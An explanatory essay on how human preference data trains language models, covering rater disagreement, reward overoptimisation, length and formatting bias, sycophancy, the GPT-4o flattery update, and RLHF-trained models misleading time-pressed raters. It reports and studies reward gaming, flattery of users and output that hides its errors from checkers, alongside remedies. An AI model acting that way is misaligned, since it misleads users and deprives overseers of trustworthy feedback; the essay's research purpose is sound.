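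An answer everybody can accept risks having little content. A compromise on a moral question may satisfy nobody who cares about the issue, and a compromise between a true and a false answer to a factual question is false.

### When developers should overrule raters

Most supporters of preserving disagreement accept that some of it should not count. Chua and colleagues say that a losing answer is not always valid. Aroyo and Welty first remove the least clear sentences, so that no rater is penalised for receiving a confusing batch, and then discard the work of raters who consistently disagree with the crowd and rarely agree with anyone else. This protects dissenters who agree with one another, but a rater who alone sees a real problem would look careless.

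Disagreements caused by factual errors are the easiest to handle. If 30 per cent of raters believe that antibiotics cure flu, a developer should correct them rather than train a model to agree with them. Conitzer and colleagues note that developers could give more weight to experienced raters, although this departs from the democratic principle that all votes count equally. Giving a doctor's ratings extra weight is easy to justify for questions about doses, but much harder for jokes or abortion law.

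Developers can also overrule raters' preferences when following them would harm other people. A majority of raters might prefer an answer that mocks a small religious group, but the group's members should be treated decently whatever the majority prefers. Anyone who overrules a majority still needs a reason that does not depend on how many people agree with it, such as a right that the answer would violate. People disagree about rights too, so somebody has to take responsibility for the decision.

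A developer who can label dissent as error could abuse that power. Conitzer and colleagues ask whether corrections for human bias might remove valuable information, or even be used to discard inconvenient feedback. Other people can check for this only if the individual judgements are preserved. The original public release of HelpSteer2 left out the pairs on which raters disagreed most and gave only combined scores for the rest. Zhang and colleagues could study those disagreements because the dataset's creators helped them recover and publish each rater's scores.

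## What happens when a model is trained to please raters

Whichever way developers combine raters' judgements, they usually end up with a score and then train a language model to raise it. A score that predicts raters' choices well can still be a bad target, because developers check a reward model's accuracy on typical answers, but training searches for the answers that score highest. Some of those score highly only because the reward model is wrong about them.

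This is another example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who warned in 1975 that statistical patterns in the economy tend to break down when policymakers rely on them for control.

### Forty exclamation marks

Suppose raters compare thousands of jokes. Lively jokes tend to win, and they also tend to end with an exclamation mark, so the reward model learns to count both:

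$$\text{score} = f + 0.5\,e$$

Here *f* is a good estimate, out of 10, of how funny the joke is, and *e* is the number of exclamation marks. No joke in the data has more than two, so exclamation marks add at most one point, and the reward model's scores usually match the raters' judgments.

A language model then learns to maximise this score. Making a joke one point funnier is hard, but adding two exclamation marks earns the same reward. A dull joke worth 2 points scores 22 with forty exclamation marks, while the funniest possible joke scores 10 without any. The average score rises as the jokes get worse, much as the boat in CoastRunners earned more points by circling a lagoon.

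Each rater in this example did her job by picking the joke she found funnier, but her choice didn't show whether the wit or the punctuation had decided it. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the similar example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. People assume that the student wanted small classes, not a university that comes earlier in the alphabet, but the Bradley–Terry model includes no background knowledge that would favour one explanation over the other.

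A developer could discover the fault by showing raters the joke with forty exclamation marks, because they would reject it. The same check would not help with the writer who clicks on flattering reviews of her short story, since she would click on an even more flattering one. This roughly separates two kinds of failure. If raters dislike the answers that score highest, the reward model has learned the wrong pattern from their choices, and optimisation has exposed the error. If they like answers that are bad by some independent standard, the error was already in the rankings.

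### How quality rises and then falls

Measuring the first kind of failure precisely takes a great many human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a language model against one of the smaller models and used the gold model to check whether the answers had improved.

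They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was *best-of-n*, which generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest score. In both cases the small model's score went on rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. In slightly changed notation, the gold scores followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

where *d* is the square root of the average drift from the starting model, and *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the reward model. To take invented numbers, if *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.25, best-of-*n* peaks at a drift of 4, which means picking the best of about 150 answers. At a drift of 16 the whole gain has gone. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted what happened with up to 60,000.

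Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any that the reward model was trained on, where a pattern such as "longer is better" no longer holds. Random error in the scores cannot explain the fall. Suppose a score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves of equal width. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then expected to be only 1 point better than average. More optimisation would still improve the answers, but by half as much as the scores suggest.

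Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. A larger language model gained less from training because it started with better answers, but it over-optimised no more than a smaller one.

These experiments used GPT-3-era models and left out rater mistakes, because the gold model's score was correct by definition. Stiennon and colleagues had already seen the same decline in summaries judged by people, so it is not an artefact of the design.

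#### What researchers have found since

Rafailov and colleagues reported in 2024 that methods such as DPO, which train directly on rankings without a separate reward model, produce the same rise and fall.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and asked how much optimisation a given number of comparisons can support. Their answer is roughly

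$$\text{gain} \propto \sqrt{\min\{K,\ \ln M\}}$$

where *K* is the drift and *M* the number of comparisons. The logarithm has a simple source. In *M* comparisons, raters see at most 2*M* different answers, so the most anyone can learn is which of those is best, and the best of many random draws from a bell curve improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. Squaring the number of comparisons, say from 600 to 360,000, doubles the logarithm and raises the attainable gain by only about 41 per cent. It also justifies about twice as much drift. Going further than that means optimising for errors.

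Aouad and colleagues increased the data from 600 comparisons to 300,000, and the formula fitted the peak gold scores very well across that range. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the sharply diminishing returns are more certain than the exact shape of the curve. They did not test the formula with human raters or by training a language model with reinforcement learning.

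### Longer answers

Answer length is the best-documented real counterpart to the exclamation marks. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter models on three preference datasets. They then measured how much the reward had risen among answers of similar length. The rest of the increase came from writing longer answers.

| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
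|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the preferences | Human raters | Upvotes | Generated by a language model |
| Longer answer preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Share of the reward gain due to length | 98% | 47% | 73% |

The WebGPT column shows how a reward model, and then training against it, can amplify a slight preference. Raters chose the longer answer only a little more than half the time, a mild preference that may have been reasonable, since longer answers can be more informative. Yet the reward model's scores followed length closely, and training then raised the reward almost entirely by making answers longer, from an average of 100 tokens (words or parts of words) to 230. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models learned little from most pairs of answers and made confident predictions mainly on a small number of easy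 pairs, in which the longer answer usually won.

The researchers also replaced the reward model with a reward based only on how close an answer came to a target length. The resulting model's answers beat the starting model's in 56 per cent of comparisons on WebGPT, 59 per cent on Stack Exchange and 64 per cent on RLCD. Training on the learned reward gave 58, 58 and 63 per cent.

The language models that judged these contests may favour length, but that can't fully explain the results. Choosing the longest of eight answers from the starting model produced even longer text on WebGPT and RLCD, yet those answers won only 48 and 52 per cent of the time. Training for length apparently also taught the model to write more descriptively. The result still reflects poorly on the reward models, which were trained on thousands of judgements and did no better than a word count.

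### What else the comparisons reward

Researchers can only check for a feature such as length if they have already thought of it. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) looked for such features without choosing them in advance. For each of seven preference datasets, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes the difference between two answers using a few features out of a possible 32. A language model named each feature, and the researchers then estimated how much it changed an answer's chance of being preferred, with length held constant. On average, predicting preferences from these features achieved 67 per cent of a full reward model's improvement over guessing.

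Layout strongly affected which answers raters preferred. In Chatbot Arena, headings, lists and bold type raised an answer's chance of winning by 19 percentage points. In the Community Alignment data, using paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered that chance by 48 percentage points, although an estimated 18 per cent of raters preferred paragraphs.

Other preferences depended on who was choosing. Flippant jokes helped an answer on Reddit and in Chatbot Arena but hurt it in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Developers often mix such datasets, and a reward model trained on the mixture would get contradictory signals about when to reward jokes.

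Developers need to know why raters reward or penalise a feature. Community Alignment raters marked down answers that stressed environmental sustainability by 34 points. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that the raters did this because sustainability had little to do with the questions, not because they objected to it. A reward model could easily learn to penalise the subject everywhere, including in answers to people who ask about it. As with the exclamation marks, the model would have learned the wrong rule from sound choices.

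Refusal was the strongest feature in Chatbot Arena's votes. Answers that refused a request did 31 points worse, and the answers that beat them often contained the toxic or sexual material the user had asked for. Visitors meant those votes, so a reward model that learns from them to favour unsafe answers has fitted the rankings correctly. When Movva and colleagues reversed up to 1,000 of these votes before training, the reward model's accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9 to 46.2 per cent (guessing would score 25), and its other abilities did not get worse.

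### Flattery

Researchers call a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear *sycophancy*. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a study in which a user's simple statement of opinion, such as "I believe the answer is X", led models to agree with a false belief 63.7 per cent of the time on average across seven model families.

Human feedback is an obvious possible cause of sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues labelled pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data by 23 features and estimated which features predicted the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the most predictive. Raters also favoured truthful answers, so they did not reward flattery unconditionally.

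A rater who prefers an answer that agrees with the user may just be recognising a good answer, because agreement is often correct. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore used a language model to judge both how far an answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. Raters chose the more agreeable answer in 35.5 per cent of Anthropic's answer pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9 per cent, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. When users made unfounded claims about morality or their relationships, Chatbot Arena voters favoured agreement by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters leaned slightly against it.

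Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these figures weaken the simple account that raters teach models to flatter. They are right that raters' preference for agreement is mild and depends on who is rating. But they trained no model on the comparisons, and the WebGPT results show that training can amplify a mild preference. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59 per cent of the time in both Anthropic's data and Chatbot Arena. Longer answers won less often than that on WebGPT, yet length still came to dominate in training. Models can also learn to agree with the user about as easily as they learn to write more.

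The same researchers did test optimisation against AI judges. Without mentioning flattery, they asked a language model to write rubrics for admirable qualities. The rubric for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views", and the one for social harmony favoured avoiding contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". For each of 20 qualities, they trained one copy of a small model on a rubric that promoted the quality and another on a rubric that promoted its opposite. The gap in inappropriate agreement between the two copies grew from 0.3 percentage points after 10 training steps to 1.7 after 500 and 3.0 after 1,000. By then, the gap was in the same direction for all 20 qualities.

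The researchers chose those qualities because they seemed likely to encourage flattery, while 20 qualities chosen at random produced gaps in both directions. The experiment shows that developers can't avoid the problem just by replacing raters with a judge and well-intentioned criteria.

A model's prompt can also increase flattery without further training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a short profile of the user before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini.

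#### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Three days later, it began withdrawing the update. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it sometimes favours agreeable answers. OpenAI's shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company focused too much on short-term feedback.

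Most of the tests before release had gone well, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI did not require a test for sycophancy before a launch. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update on the strength of the favourable numbers, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since said that it will block a launch over such impressions even when users' ratings look good.

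This is strong evidence that optimising for approval can go wrong in a real product, but weaker evidence against rankings. A thumbs-up rates a single answer and comes from the person being flattered, whereas a hired rater compares two answers to someone else's question. OpenAI also called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish separate tests of each change.

#### What flattery does to the people who like it

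In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50 per cent more often than people did, even when users described manipulating or deceiving someone. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model. Those who talked to a flattering model became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship.

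The participants also rated the flattering answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. The judgements themselves were flawed, because the participants sincerely preferred the answers that served them worse. A friend of the participant, or the other person in the quarrel, might have ranked the answers differently, but neither is usually asked.

### Approval without accuracy

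Raters can also reward a wrong answer because they cannot tell that it is wrong. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes to judge either a model's answers to questions about a long text or computer programs it had written. People approved of the model's output more often after it was trained with RLHF, but the output was no more likely to be correct.

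The clearest result is that people accepted a larger share of the wrong answers as correct, up 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 points for the programs. Some of the trained model's faulty programs passed the checks people thought to run, and they were harder to read.

This result required both the raters and the optimisation. People already miss more mistakes in confident answers, but before training nothing pushed the model towards the mistakes that people miss. Training removed the errors that raters caught, because those lost reward, and left the ones they missed. This can happen without anyone intending to deceive. The raters in this study were short of time, though, and would presumably have accepted fewer bad programs if they had been able to spend an hour on each.

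### How much the remedies help

Developers know about these effects and have ways to limit them. The oldest is the drift penalty. In one test by Singhal and colleagues, a model rewarded only for length on RLCD, with no drift penalty, won 51 per cent of comparisons with the starting model. With the penalty it won 64 per cent, so the penalty improved the result even with a very crude reward. But when the researchers tripled the penalty in ordinary training on WebGPT, the average answer shrank from 230 tokens to 120, and the shorter answers won only 45 per cent of comparisons with the longer ones. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. It kept the model from going far past the peak but did not make the peak higher.

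Fresh comparisons can raise the peak. If developers stop at intervals, ask raters about the model's latest answers and train a new reward model, raters get to see the joke with forty exclamation marks and reject it. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting reinforcement learning into *k* rounds adds

$$b\,d \ln k$$

to the final gold score, or about 1.4*bd* for four rounds. They derived this from their formula under simplifying assumptions and did not test it. Fresh comparisons also leave the second kind of failure untouched, because raters who like flattery will go on choosing it.

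Training several reward models and distrusting answers on which they disagree also helps. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in 2023 that this reduces over-optimisation but does not eliminate it, because reward models trained on the same data tend to make the same errors.

Correcting the data works better on some datasets than on others. Singhal and colleagues removed comparisons until longer and shorter answers won equally often. On Stack Exchange, the resulting model wrote shorter answers than the starting model and beat the ordinary RLHF model 57 per cent of the time. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5 to 52.6 per cent, so it had apparently learned little besides length. The same may happen with creative writing, where most reward models already score close to chance.

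Developers can also ask raters to explain their choices. Wojtowicz and colleagues showed people a model's plain-language guesses about why they chose as they did, and let them correct the guesses. In experiments with about 450 people on moral dilemmas and 449 on films, these corrections improved predictions of the participants' other choices. A rater could use such a system to say that an exclamation mark in a response did not affect their choice.

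*Style-controlled evaluation* corrects the comparison between models instead of the training. It adds measures of style to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r_A - r_B + \gamma\,(s_A - s_B)\big)$$

Here *s* records features such as an answer's length and its number of headings, and γ is their estimated effect on votes. The scores *r* then rank the models as if they had all written in the same style. When Chatbot Arena introduced this in 2024, some small models with long, heavily formatted answers dropped several places. Yann Dubois and colleagues made a similar correction for length to AlpacaEval, an automatic test with a language model as judge. AlpacaEval's correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking rose from 0.94 to 0.98. However, the correction underrates models whose answers are longer for good reason.

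None of these methods helps a rater who can't see that an answer is wrong. One way to give her more information is to have two models argue for different answers. Akbir Khan and colleagues tried this in 2024 with questions about long stories that the judges had not read. People chose the right answer 60 per cent of the time without help and 88 per cent after reading a debate between two models that could quote from the story. When the researchers optimised the models to be more persuasive, the judges became more accurate, the reverse of what happened in Wen's study. A persuasive falsehood is harder to sustain when an equally capable opponent is rewarded for exposing it. But the opponent needs a fact in the text to quote, and there may not be one in a dispute about whether a joke is funny or a lie is kind.
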